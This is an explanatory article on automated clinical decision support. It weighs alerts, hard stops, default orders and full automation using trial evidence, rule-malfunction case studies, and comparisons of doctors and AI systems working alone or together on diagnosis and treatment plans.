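# Fully automated clinical decision support: benefits, harms and the risk patients will accept

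## What separates advice from automatic action, and when automation should help

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to advise on, or carry out, a step in that patient's care. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists mostly encounter it in the electronic health record when they prescribe a drug or order a test. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, trace the first computer versions to the 1970s, when the programs were time-consuming and seldom left universities. The software spread widely in the United States after a 2009 law paid hospitals and clinics to adopt electronic records. By 2017, more than 90% of hospitals and 80% of clinics had records with some form of decision support, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019) from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the US government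 agency that studies patient safety.

Most clinical decision support software only advises, but some acts automatically, as when an insulin pump sets its own dose. Whether more of it should do so depends on how much good the advice does now, what new harms automatic action brings, and how patients weigh the two.

Suppose a hospital doctor orders the standard dose of an antibiotic for a woman of 80. Her latest blood test shows that her kidneys clear drugs slowly, so the standard dose would build up in her body. The decision support software has a rule, written by experts, that suggests a lower dose when a patient's kidney function is below a certain level and the drug is one that the kidneys remove. It checks her record and shows the doctor a message suggesting half the dose. Newer systems use a machine-learning model, which derives patterns from past data, instead of the rule. With either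 system, the order stays the same unless the doctor changes it.

Clement McDonald, an early researcher in the field, argued in 1976 that many medical errors come from the limits of human attention and would persist however well doctors were trained. Computers are faster and more reliable than doctors at repetitive work such as checking every order against every blood result. If he was right, though, computer advice has a drawback, because each message on the screen gives doctors one more thing to attend to.

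### From recommendation to closed loop

Designers can give the same rule different levels of power over a patient's care. The clearest way to tell these levels apart is to ask what happens if the clinician does nothing.

| Level | What the system does | In the antibiotic case | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Gives output that has no effect until a clinician acts on it | Proposes half the dose | The full dose goes ahead |
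| Default order | Places an order unless a clinician cancels it | Orders half the dose and shows the doctor the order | The half dose goes ahead |
| Hard stop | Blocks an order until someone else overrides the block | Holds the full dose until a pharmacist releases it | The patient gets no antibiotic |
| Full automation | Decides and acts on the individual case, with no clinician approving it first | Changes the dose itself | The half dose goes ahead |
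| Closed loop | Repeats full automation: measures, adjusts treatment and measures again | Resets the dose after each new blood test | The dose keeps following the blood tests |

A default order and full automation lead to the same dose if nobody intervenes, but only the default order gives a clinician the chance to cancel it before it takes effect. A hard stop is forceful, but it can only prevent an action, so its particular danger is delay.

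Hospitals have already tried automating some narrow steps. Heidelberg hospital in Germany switches many patients from their usual drugs to equivalents on the hospital's own list, and it found that one substitution in five was wrong. It then built an algorithm to do the switching. Of 202 cases, the algorithm could handle 91.6% automatically and without error, Sutton and colleagues report. That is about 185 switches, and a run of 185 without a mistake is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.6%. (Sutton and colleagues also use the phrase "closed loop" for a drug supply chain in which computers track each step from prescription to bedside. That is a different thing from the closed loop in the table, because clinicians still choose the treatment.)

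An override is a clinician's rejection of an alert or recommendation. Clinician review is a clinician's check of the system's decision, before or after it takes effect. A pharmacist who checks the week's automatic dose changes every Friday is doing clinician review, but too late to prevent a wrong dose on Monday. Escalation means that the system hands a case to a clinician because the system is uncertain or the case is outside its limits. The antibiotic system might, for example, escalate every patient on dialysis. A system can therefore be fully automated even if it escalates some cases, as long as nobody approves its decisions in the rest.

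### What advice achieves on its own

The largest body of evidence concerns recommendations. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials with about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the care the software recommended, such as a vaccination or a suitable drug, by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). The median share in the control groups was 39.4%, so about 45% of patients in a typical trial received the recommended care with decision support. Counting only the best result from each trial raised the gain to 8.5 points, which would still leave more than half of patients without the recommended care.

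Gains varied very widely around the average, and in the top quarter of trials they ranged from 10 to 62 points. Kwan and colleagues looked for features that would explain the variation. They found larger gains in trials in children and in trials with a low starting level of recommended care, but these two features explained almost none of the variation. A hospital that installs a new system therefore has little basis for predicting whether it will see large gains.

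Effects on patients' health were much smaller. Thirty of the trials reported clinical results such as blood pressure control, bleeding or death. The median improvement was 0.3 points, and the middle half of results ranged from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 1.9. One reason is that many recommended steps are only loosely connected to patients' outcomes, so even perfect compliance would change those outcomes little. Automating such a step so that it happens every time would therefore do little more good than carrying it out half the time.

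*Effectiveness of a Hospital-Based Computerized Decision Support System on Clinician Recommendations* (Moja, Polo Friz and colleagues, 2019) shows the same pattern in a trial that randomised 6,480 patients on the internal medicine wards of Vimercate Hospital in Italy. A commercial system applied 262 rules to every patient's record and generated reminders in both groups, but doctors saw them only for patients in the intervention group. Doctors resolved 38.0% of the problems behind the reminders when the reminders were visible and 33.7% when they were hidden, a gain of about four problems in every hundred. In the intervention group, 5.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 6.2% in the control group, a difference well within chance. The median stay was eight days in both groups.

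The trial has limits that could hide a larger effect. The same doctors treated patients in both groups, so reminders about patients in one group may have changed how they treated patients in the other. The reminders did not interrupt the doctors' work, and the hospital switched on all 262 rules without first removing those that were of little use there. The study was too small to detect a modest change in mortality, and most of the rules did not concern life-threatening problems. The trial is fair evidence that broad, unobtrusive advice changes practice only slightly, but it can't show with much confidence whether such advice saves lives.

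Decision support systems differ in how insistently they give advice. Kwan and colleagues distinguish "pull" advice, which the clinician must click to see, from "push" advice, which appears in full without a click. An interruptive alert stops all other work until the clinician dismisses it, and some systems also require a written reason for the decision. Trials of systems that required acknowledgement and a reason showed gains 4.8 points larger than trials without that feature. Trials in which the clinician could carry out the recommended action through the system itself showed gains 4.4 points larger. The second difference gives some support to the idea behind automation, because it suggests that some of the benefit is lost between agreeing with the advice and acting on it.

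However, both figures compare trials in different hospitals, and other differences between those hospitals could explain them. Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, avoided that problem by collecting 66 trials that tested one version of a system directly against another. Advice that appeared automatically did better than advice on request, by a margin they class as large (at least 20 points). Requiring the clinician to respond made little or no difference, although only a few trials tested this and the reviewers had low certainty in the result. They excluded systems that clinicians had to obey, so the finding does not apply to hard stops.

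These results are modest partly because clinicians often do not use the software. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, pooled 55 studies of systems whose use was voluntary and found that clinicians used them on 34.2% of the occasions when they could have (95% confidence interval 23.2 to 47.1). Only about one in eight otherwise eligible studies reported this figure. It does not show whether clinicians who read the advice agreed with it.

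Override rates come closer to measuring agreement. In AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, which covers research published from 2015 to April 2023, clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of drug alerts, depending on the study. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), a later meta-analysis, likewise starts from the finding that prescribers override most warnings about drugs that react badly with each other.

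Doctors were often right to override the alerts. Across the studies in the AHRQ review, between 29% and 100% of overrides were appropriate, and between 8% and 83% of alerts were clinically relevant, with most results between 20% and 40%. Doctors commonly overrode an alert because the patient already tolerated the drug, the benefit outweighed the risk, or no reasonable alternative existed. Alerts that drew on the patient's other illnesses and blood results were more often relevant. In one comparison of two commercial products on the same patients, the product that used more of the record produced 93% fewer alerts and was more accurate.

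An override rate includes both good advice that clinicians wrongly ignored and bad advice that they rightly refused. Automation would carry out both, so patients would benefit from the good advice but lose the protection of a clinician refusing the bad. Judging automation therefore requires counting the two kinds of override separately.

Kwan and colleagues point out that an AI tool that works by alerting clinicians will still be limited by the small to moderate effects that alerts usually have. Better algorithms alone would therefore not solve the problem. Their search ended in August 2019, so the trials predate current AI systems, but the point is about the last step, where a person has to notice the output and respond.

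### Why the net benefit is hard to estimate

AHRQ found that the benefits of decision support cannot yet be weighed against its harms, because the evidence on each generally came from different studies in different settings. Its review drew on 27 systematic reviews, one overview of reviews and five primary studies. Hospitals that reported fewer prescribing errors had usually not measured how much staff time and attention the alerts took, and the studies of alert overrides came from other hospitals with other software.

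The evidence on benefits is weaker than the number of publications suggests. AHRQ had moderate confidence that decision support reduces medication errors and low confidence that it reduces adverse drug events (injuries from drug treatment). Most of the studies compared a hospital before and after installation, with no control group. In the one meta-analysis restricted to stronger designs, the odds of a medication error with computerised ordering and decision support were 0.74 times those under usual care, but the confidence interval (0.31 to 1.79) included a substantial increase in errors. Comparisons of improved systems with standard ones gave more precise results, with odds ratios of 0.85 (0.74 to 0.97) for medication errors and 0.82 (0.71 to 0.94) for adverse drug events.

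The AHRQ review lists four harms: errors caused by the ordering systems themselves, overdependence on alerts, burnout, and alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many alerts begin to dismiss them all. The system-caused errors affected between 0.3% and 6.3% of prescriptions, depending on the study. None of the studies behind these findings had a design strong enough to meet AHRQ's criteria on effectiveness. By the end of 2024, the evidence had changed little for drug interaction warnings, which are among the most common alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review that searched the literature up to that date, starts from the premise that the warnings' effect on patients' outcomes is unproven.

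### A simple model of when automation helps

The simple arithmetic model below shows which quantities a fair comparison would need. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from a published study.

Let *p* be the share of the system's recommendations that are correct. Let *a* be the share of correct recommendations that clinicians follow, and *r* the share of wrong ones they reject. Let *B* be the benefit to the patient of a correct action and *H* the harm of a wrong one. Both are measured on the same scale, relative to what happens if nobody acts on the recommendation.

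With advice, the average result per recommendation is *paB* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*H*. The patient gains when the clinician follows right advice and loses when the clinician lets wrong advice through. With full automation every recommendation takes effect, and the average result is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. Subtracting one from the other gives the condition under which automation does better:

*p*(1 − *a*)*B* > (1 − *p*)*rH*

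The left side is the benefit lost when clinicians ignore correct recommendations, and the right side is the harm avoided when they catch wrong ones.

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and clinicians follow half of its right recommendations and reject 80% of its wrong ones (*p* = 0.95, *a* = 0.5, *r* = 0.8). Out of 1,000 recommendations, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. If the system only advises, patients receive 475 right actions and 10 wrong ones, compared with 950 right and 50 wrong if it acts automatically. Automation adds 475 right actions and 40 wrong ones, so it is better than advice as long as one wrong action does less than about 11.9 times as much harm as one right action does good.

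If clinicians instead follow 90% of the right recommendations and nothing else changes, advice alone delivers 855 right actions. Automation then adds only 95 more, but still adds 40 wrong ones. The limit falls to about 2.4 because clinicians leave fewer right actions undone, even though accuracy is the same.

The table gives the limit on *H*/*B* for other levels of accuracy, with *r* kept at 0.8. Automation does better than advice when the true ratio is below this limit.

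| Share of recommendations that are right (*p*) | Clinicians follow half of the right ones (*a* = 0.5) | Clinicians follow 90% of the right ones (*a* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61.9 | 12.4 |
| 0.95 | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.80 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Many existing drug alerts fall roughly in the bottom row, if a clinically relevant alert counts as a right recommendation. Turning these alerts into automatic actions would be a mistake unless the wrong actions were nearly harmless, so low compliance with the alerts is not a reason to automate them.

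Advice and automation lead to different actions only when the clinician overrides a recommendation, so the limit on *H*/*B* equals the number of mistaken overrides divided by the number of sound ones. Researchers have measured this ratio, at least roughly. For alerts about drug doses in patients with poor kidney function (the antibiotic case above), between 27% and 87.5% of overrides were judged appropriate in studies in the AHRQ review. At 27%, there were about 2.7 mistaken overrides for every sound one, and automation would do better even if a wrong dose change did twice as much harm as a right one did good. At 87.5%, the limit is about 0.14, and a hospital should leave the decision with its doctors unless a wrong change does very little harm compared with the good a right one does. Whether to automate this kind of alert can therefore depend on the hospital.

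The model leaves out several things that matter in practice, including speed. In the Moja trial, the problems that doctors resolved took an average of 5.2 days with reminders and 5.6 days without. An automatic change could take effect at once, so the model undervalues automation where delay harms the patient.

It also assumes that a clinician is there to receive the advice. For patients without one, a recommendation leads to no action, whether it is right or wrong, so *a* = 0 and *r* = 1. A system that is right 95% of the time would then be worth having as long as a wrong action did less than 19 times as much harm as a right one did good. The case for automation can be much stronger where doctors are scarce, if the system is as accurate for patients there as for those its developers tested it on.

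Repeated errors weigh against full automation. A tired doctor's slip usually harms one patient, while a faulty rule treats every similar patient wrongly until somebody notices. The model assumes a fixed average accuracy, but a software update or a change in how a laboratory codes its results can make *p* drop sharply overnight for a whole group of patients. If the system only gave advice, clinicians would reject some of the resulting errors and might report the problem. With full automation, catching these errors depends on escalation and later clinician review.

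Finally, *a* and *r* change over time. Clinicians who rely on a system may lose some of their skill (deskilling) and may accept its output without checking it enough (automation bias). If *r* dropped from 0.8 to 0.2 in the first example, the limit would rise from 11.9 to 47.5. Automation would look better only because clinicians had become worse at checking the system's output, and a hospital might then do more good by improving their checking than by automating.

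Researchers can measure *p*, *a* and *r* by observing what systems and clinicians do. The ratio of *H* to *B* compares how bad a harm is with how good a benefit is, so it depends partly on the values of the patient who will experience both. Regulators have ways to ask patients about this tradeoff, such as the maximum acceptable risk, which is the highest added chance of a stated harm that a person would accept for a stated benefit.

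A system could set the painkiller dose for two patients recovering from surgery. A correct adjustment gives a patient a day with little pain, while a wrong one causes a day of drowsiness and confusion. The first patient thinks the confused day is twice as bad as the comfortable day is good, and the second thinks it is four times as bad. If their nurses follow only half of the system's correct recommendations, automation is better for both patients because both ratios are below the limit of 11.9. If the nurses follow 90%, the limit is 2.4, so the first patient should prefer automation and the second should prefer that a nurse decide.

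## Alerts that block an order and orders placed by default

Hard stops and default orders come closer to full automation than advice does, because the software's decision stands unless someone overrides it. Randomised trials of each give some idea of what happens when software acts on its own, although clinicians in these trials could still bypass it.

### A hard stop against a dangerous drug pair

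Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the dose that works is close to the dose that causes harm. *Adherence to Guidelines for Avoiding Drug Interactions Associated with Warfarin* links this narrow margin to frequent serious bleeding in the gut and brain. Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic, slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, so a patient who takes both may bleed on a warfarin dose that was safe before. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, called the pair "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Most drug warnings concern much weaker dangers, so this interaction was a favourable test for a forceful alert.

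In a trial published in 2010, Strom and his colleagues randomised 1,981 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, at two Philadelphia hospitals that used a commercial ordering system. For half of the clinicians, whenever they ordered both drugs together, or ordered one for a patient already on the other, a window popped up with the message that the system could not process the order. The researchers called this a "nearly" hard stop because there were two ways round it, which HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes. The clinician could record that the antibiotic was to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection in people with weak immune systems, or could bypass the computer and phone the pharmacist. The other half worked under the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination.

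The researchers counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the comparison group. That difference of almost 44 percentage points is far larger than the average gain of about six points in trials of decision support that gives advice.

The ten-minute measure probably overstates the difference in what patients received, because some of the pharmacists' calls may have changed an order later. It also doesn't measure whether the patient needed the drug, so an urgent and justified order that a doctor gave up on would count as a success.

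The researchers had planned a seven-month trial, but it ended after six months because of treatment delays for four patients in the hard-stop group. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The published abstract calls the delays clinically important. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm, but Strom told HealthExec that the alert had "caused harm".

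The university's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because its members thought the hard stop so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical. They allowed the trial only with monitoring for harm, which revealed the delays. The hospitals then abandoned the alert, as AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) records, and went back to calls from pharmacists.

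The early stop is good evidence that a hard stop can delay necessary treatment even when it is well targeted and clinicians have a way around it. It does not prove that the alert did more harm than good. Four delays in 194 alerts is about 2%, but with so few events the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 5%. The published results also do not compare the two groups on bleeding, the harm the alert was meant to prevent.

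A rough calculation shows how much depends on that missing figure. If the comparison group's rate had applied to the 194 hard-stop alerts, clinicians would have given about 85 fewer desired responses. If each of those 85 responses kept a patient off the combination and so avoided a 1% chance of serious bleeding, the alert would have prevented about one bleed, compared with four delays in treatment. If the chance were 10%, it would have prevented eight or nine. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm would still depend on how ill the four patients became while they waited.

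Penn Medicine reported that about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals still received both drugs after the trial, and the combination was justified for some of them, such as patients with HIV. A fully automated system that cancelled such orders would have to identify these exceptions from the patient's record alone.

### What other hard stops have achieved

Blocking the order seems to have mattered more than demanding the clinician's attention. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a milder alert against prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians had to respond to the alert but could then continue with the order, and it worked no better than the commercial system's passive alert. The two trials involved different drug pairs, so the comparison is loose, but the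 result fits the earlier finding that requiring a response to advice adds little.

In 2018, a team at Yale University reviewed 32 articles on hard stops for the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* (JAMIA). According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies that measured the delivery of care found an improvement, but only half of those that measured patients' health did. The improvements included fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer allergic reactions to drugs.

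Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which let the clinician continue after giving a reason. Hard stops did better in three, and the two kinds of alert did equally well in the fourth, which was about reminders to renew orders for physical restraints. None of the studies compared adverse events between the two, so the Yale review cannot show whether delays like those in Philadelphia are common.

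Clinicians also found ways to avoid the blocks. When one hospital required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template, the doctors stopped using the template, and record-keeping did not improve. Researchers in another study suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold that triggered the alert. False entries are a particular problem for automation, because another rule may later use them as if they were true. Users were more accepting of the blocks where hospitals had involved them in the design and responded quickly to complaints.

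### Consultations ordered by default

A large trial tested default orders for palliative care, in which specialists relieve the symptoms of seriously ill patients and help them decide which treatments they want. Katherine Courtright, the University of Pennsylvania doctor who led the trial, told Healio (2024) that clinicians often put off calling these specialists until a patient's last days or weeks.

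*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at 11 US hospitals from 2016 to 2018. The patients were 65 or older and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. The trial used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital began with usual care and switched to default orders on a randomly chosen date. Under usual care, doctors ordered a palliative care consultation if they chose to. After the switch, the electronic record ordered one for every eligible patient, and the doctor could cancel it. The hospitals did not have to hire more palliative care staff.

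The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days. With default orders, 43.9% of patients received a consultation, compared with 16.6% with usual care. The consultations also happened earlier, 3.4 days after admission compared with 4.6.

Length of stay, the main outcome, hardly changed. Patients in both groups stayed about five days, and the estimated difference in the median was −0.53% (95% confidence interval −3.51% to 2.53%). Courtright and colleagues assigned patients who died the longest stay in the calculation, so that an early death would not count as a quick recovery. Deaths in hospital were also similar, at 4.7% with default orders and 4.2% with usual care, and after statistical adjustment the difference could easily be due to chance.

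Doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders for palliative care, according to HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain*, yet more than half of the patients still saw no specialist. The default meant that doctors no longer had to ask for a specialist, but there may have been too few specialists to see everyone. The National Institute on Aging, which funded the trial, suggests testing default orders together with more staff.

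A default achieves this only if the order goes ahead when the clinician does nothing. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood pressure treatment in patients with kidney disease, an alert offered family doctors a drug order with the box already ticked. They still had to sign the order, and they signed only about a third of the orders they placed that way.

### Why more orders may not mean better outcomes

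In both trials, the intervention made the intended action much more common, but neither trial showed that patients did better overall. A benefit can be lost at several steps between the order and the patient.

The first is dilution. Default orders led to consultations for about 27 more patients in every hundred, so any benefit to those 27 is averaged over all hundred. HealthDay reports that hospital stays were almost 10% shorter among patients who had a consultation because of the default order. If that is right, the average stay across all patients should fall by roughly 2.7%, which is within the trial's confidence interval. The trial therefore rules out a large effect on the average stay, but not a worthwhile effect on the patients who gained a consultation.

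Length of stay may also be the wrong outcome to measure, because a patient can spend the same five days in hospital with much less pain. Patients in the default group more often left hospital for a hospice (adjusted odds ratio 1.30) and more often had a do-not-resuscitate order (1.40). Those are improvements if they reflect what the patients wanted, but the rates alone don't show whether they do.

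In a more recent trial in cancer clinics, *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to pick out 562 patients with advanced cancer. They compared usual care with default orders for a palliative care consultation, which doctors had to justify cancelling. With default orders, 44% of patients had a consultation, compared with 8% under usual care. Treatment with cancer drugs at the end of life was also less common (6% compared with 16%). Such late treatment often brings side effects with little prospect of benefit, so this result is more persuasive than the increase in consultations.

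The recommended action may sometimes be harmful. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all the alerts improved prescribing by the studies' own measures. One alert was meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment around heart surgery, and the hospital saw more surgical wound infections after introducing it. The timing does not prove that the alert caused the increase, but a hospital that tracked only the length of antibiotic courses would have missed it.

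The two Pennsylvania-led trials also differ in how much harm a wrong decision could do. An unnecessary palliative care consultation takes up a specialist's time and may distress the patient, but the specialist can still judge whether the patient needs anything. A wrongly blocked drug leaves an ill patient untreated until somebody notices. Default orders are easiest to defend when, as with the consultations, another professional sees the patient before anything irreversible happens. The low cancellation rate in Courtright's trial is therefore weak support for automating drug treatment, which may lack that check.

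### When a connected system changes

The trials tested software that was working as designed. But a decision support rule depends on codes, units and lists that other people maintain, often in other departments, and a change to any of these can make it go wrong. For example, a laboratory might start to report creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. A normal result of 1.0 would then appear as 88, and a dosing rule written for the old unit would treat a healthy patient as having kidney failure.

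Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, traced a fault of this kind at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often damages the thyroid, so the hospital had a rule that suggested a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code in the record system changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule, which kept searching for 40.

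For the first year nothing seemed wrong, because existing patients kept the old code and new patients were not yet due a test. The number of alerts then fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped the drug and others started it under the new one. One of the researchers discovered the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert did not appear during a demonstration to colleagues. The hospital fixed it the next day. By then the system had produced about 9,800 fewer alerts than expected, a shortfall of 29%, although one patient could account for several of the missing alerts.

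The rule was only advice, so a doctor who remembered the thyroid test could still order it. If the system had ordered the tests itself for years, doctors would have had less reason to remember them, and a missing test would have looked like one that was not yet due.

Another fault at the same hospital shows how automated orders could harm patients. A rule suggested aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. It relied on an outside service to identify those drugs, and after a server restart the service stopped identifying any. For 19 days the rule advised treatment for patients who were already on it. It fired 94,343 times when about 24,751 would have been normal, so only about a quarter of its suggestions can have been valid. Doctors could see the aspirin on the patient's list and ignore the advice, but a fully automated version would have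 ordered a second drug of the same kind for many patients, raising their risk of bleeding.

Hospitals also rely mainly on clinicians to discover such faults. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 hospital information officers, a small and unrepresentative group, and 27 had experienced at least one fault. Twenty-four had learned of faults from users' reports, while only nine had found any through routine testing. Eighteen had seen changes to codes or data fields contribute to a fault.

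Override comments are one form of such reports. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert calling for blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, a transplant drug, even when they used it only as eye drops. The hospital corrected the rule after doctors wrote comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" With full automation, there would have been no alert to override, and the unnecessary tests could have continued until a patient or a laboratory complained.

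Hospitals can replace some of this protection by retesting rules whenever a connected system changes and by tracking how often each rule fires. Tracking would have revealed the aspirin fault within a day or so, but the slow decline in thyroid alerts would have been much harder to see. An automatic system also needs a safeguard against missing or implausible data. For example, if the drug service returned an empty list, the system could stop placing orders and send the affected cases to a clinician.

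## Whether a doctor's review improves on AI working alone

Many plans for medical AI give a doctor the same role as the doctors who overrode the eye-drop alert. The system proposes a diagnosis or treatment, and the doctor approves or changes it. This review takes a doctor's time on every case, and if it adds little, removing the doctor would do little harm.

The most direct test compares doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone on the same cases. Researchers have run this test several times with written cases. The evidence from real patients is less direct because a clinician always made the final decision in those studies.

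### AI advice and doctors' decisions at Cedars-Sinai

Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles, runs a virtual urgent care clinic with software from K Health. A patient opens an app, describes the problem and answers about 25 questions in five minutes. The software combines the answers with the patient's medical record, ranks the possible diagnoses, and suggests prescriptions, tests and referrals. The patient then sees a doctor by video. The software is a set of machine-learning models trained on past telehealth visits, with added rules from clinical guidelines. It is not a large language model (the technology behind ChatGPT). As a form of escalation, when the chance that a patient needs the emergency department falls in a middle range, the software suggests only that the doctor consider sending the patient there.

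Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared the software's advice with the doctors' decisions. From 1,023 visits by adults with acute symptoms in June and July 2024, they kept the 733 for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, for which earlier work had found the software accurate. They then dropped 94 visits with incomplete records, 133 in which the software withheld advice, and 45 handled by non-physicians. The remaining 461 visits are therefore a favourable sample for AI. A fully automated clinic would still need doctors to see the patients for whom the software withheld advice, about a fifth of those with these symptoms.

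In 57% of the visits, the doctor's diagnosis and plan matched the software's on every point. Four experienced physicians judged all 199 visits where the two differed and a random 85 of the rest. At least two of them judged each of these visits, using the patient's answers and a transcript of the video call. Zeltzer and colleagues weighted the ratings to represent all 461 visits.

| Rating | AI recommendation | Doctor's decision |
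|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The AI scored higher in 20.8% of visits, the doctor scored higher in 11.3%, and they scored equally in the rest. Much of the difference came from urinary symptoms, where the AI scored higher in 40.8% of visits and the doctor in 9.2%. For respiratory symptoms, which made up about two-thirds of the sample, the figures were much closer (15.9% and 11.7%).

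The raters also gave reasons for 111 visits in which the two scores differed and at least one was inadequate or worse. The AI did better in 71 of them, most often because the doctor left out a useful test or treated without one. For example, a patient with repeated urinary infections got no urine culture. Other doctors prescribed antibiotics for viral infections or failed to send a patient for an in-person examination. In a few visits the doctor overlooked a warning sign, such as eye pain in someone who wore contact lenses.

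In the other 40 visits the doctor did better. Sometimes the AI had recommended sending a young, healthy patient with COVID-19 to the emergency department. In other visits the patient told the doctor something different from what they had typed, or the doctor could see on video that the AI's diagnosis was wrong. The AI had given its advice before the video call, so it did not have the information from the call.

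Doctors had to scroll down to see the recommendations, and nobody recorded whether they did. Caroline Goldzweig, one of the senior authors, called this the study's major uncertainty, according to ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care*. The results therefore do not show that doctors read good advice and rejected it, because any doctor who never scrolled down was in effect working without AI.

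The ratings have weaknesses too. The raters knew which decisions came from the AI, and more than half of the visits where the AI and the doctor differed needed a third rater because the first two ratings were far apart. An "optimal" rating required following guidelines, which favored software with guideline rules built in. K Health, which is Cedars-Sinai's partner in the clinic, paid for the study, and its employees helped extract the data and judge the cases, though authors from outside the company led the interpretation. Nobody followed up the patients, so "potentially harmful" is the raters' prediction.

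### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

The idea that doctors might waste good AI advice is based largely on a small trial from 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to diagnose up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, along with their usual reference sources. Graders who did not know each doctor's group scored both the reasoning and the diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an estimated difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

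That last figure came from only three runs through the same six cases, and the estimated lead over doctors without AI was anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while the doctors had to write their own. The doctors may have used the chatbot poorly or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The trial tested neither explanation, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out.

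Later trials found that AI did help doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about how to treat patients. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than those without, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using conventional sources. The AI alone scored 90%, although chance could explain its lead over the two collaborating groups. Better design seems to have narrowed the gap that Goh and colleagues found, but clinicians using AI did not outscore the AI alone in either trial.

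The most recent of these trials used a much stronger model. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025, later extended), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built a test from 100 written consultations in which a general doctor had asked a Stanford specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. In April 2026, 101 general doctors each wrote plans for six of these cases: two without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked.

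Doctors wrote better plans with AI than without it, but still scored below the leading models working alone. When they used AI on a case, they averaged fewer than two exchanges with it and often left out appropriate actions it had suggested. If they had added everything the AI suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' or the AI's, so the doctors evidently knew useful things that the AI had left out.

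Part of this shortfall may come from the test's scoring, which penalises missing actions heavily. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors by AI systems. A doctor might leave routine advice out of a written plan but still give it to the patient, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many omissions involved counselling and follow-up.

They also tested AI systems as reviewers of other AI systems. Teams that combined models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work, probably because different models make different mistakes. The benefit depended on a strong model doing the final review, and some combinations did no better than the best model alone. A hospital that removes the doctor's review could therefore use a second model as a check, but it would need to show that this model catches the first one's dangerous errors.

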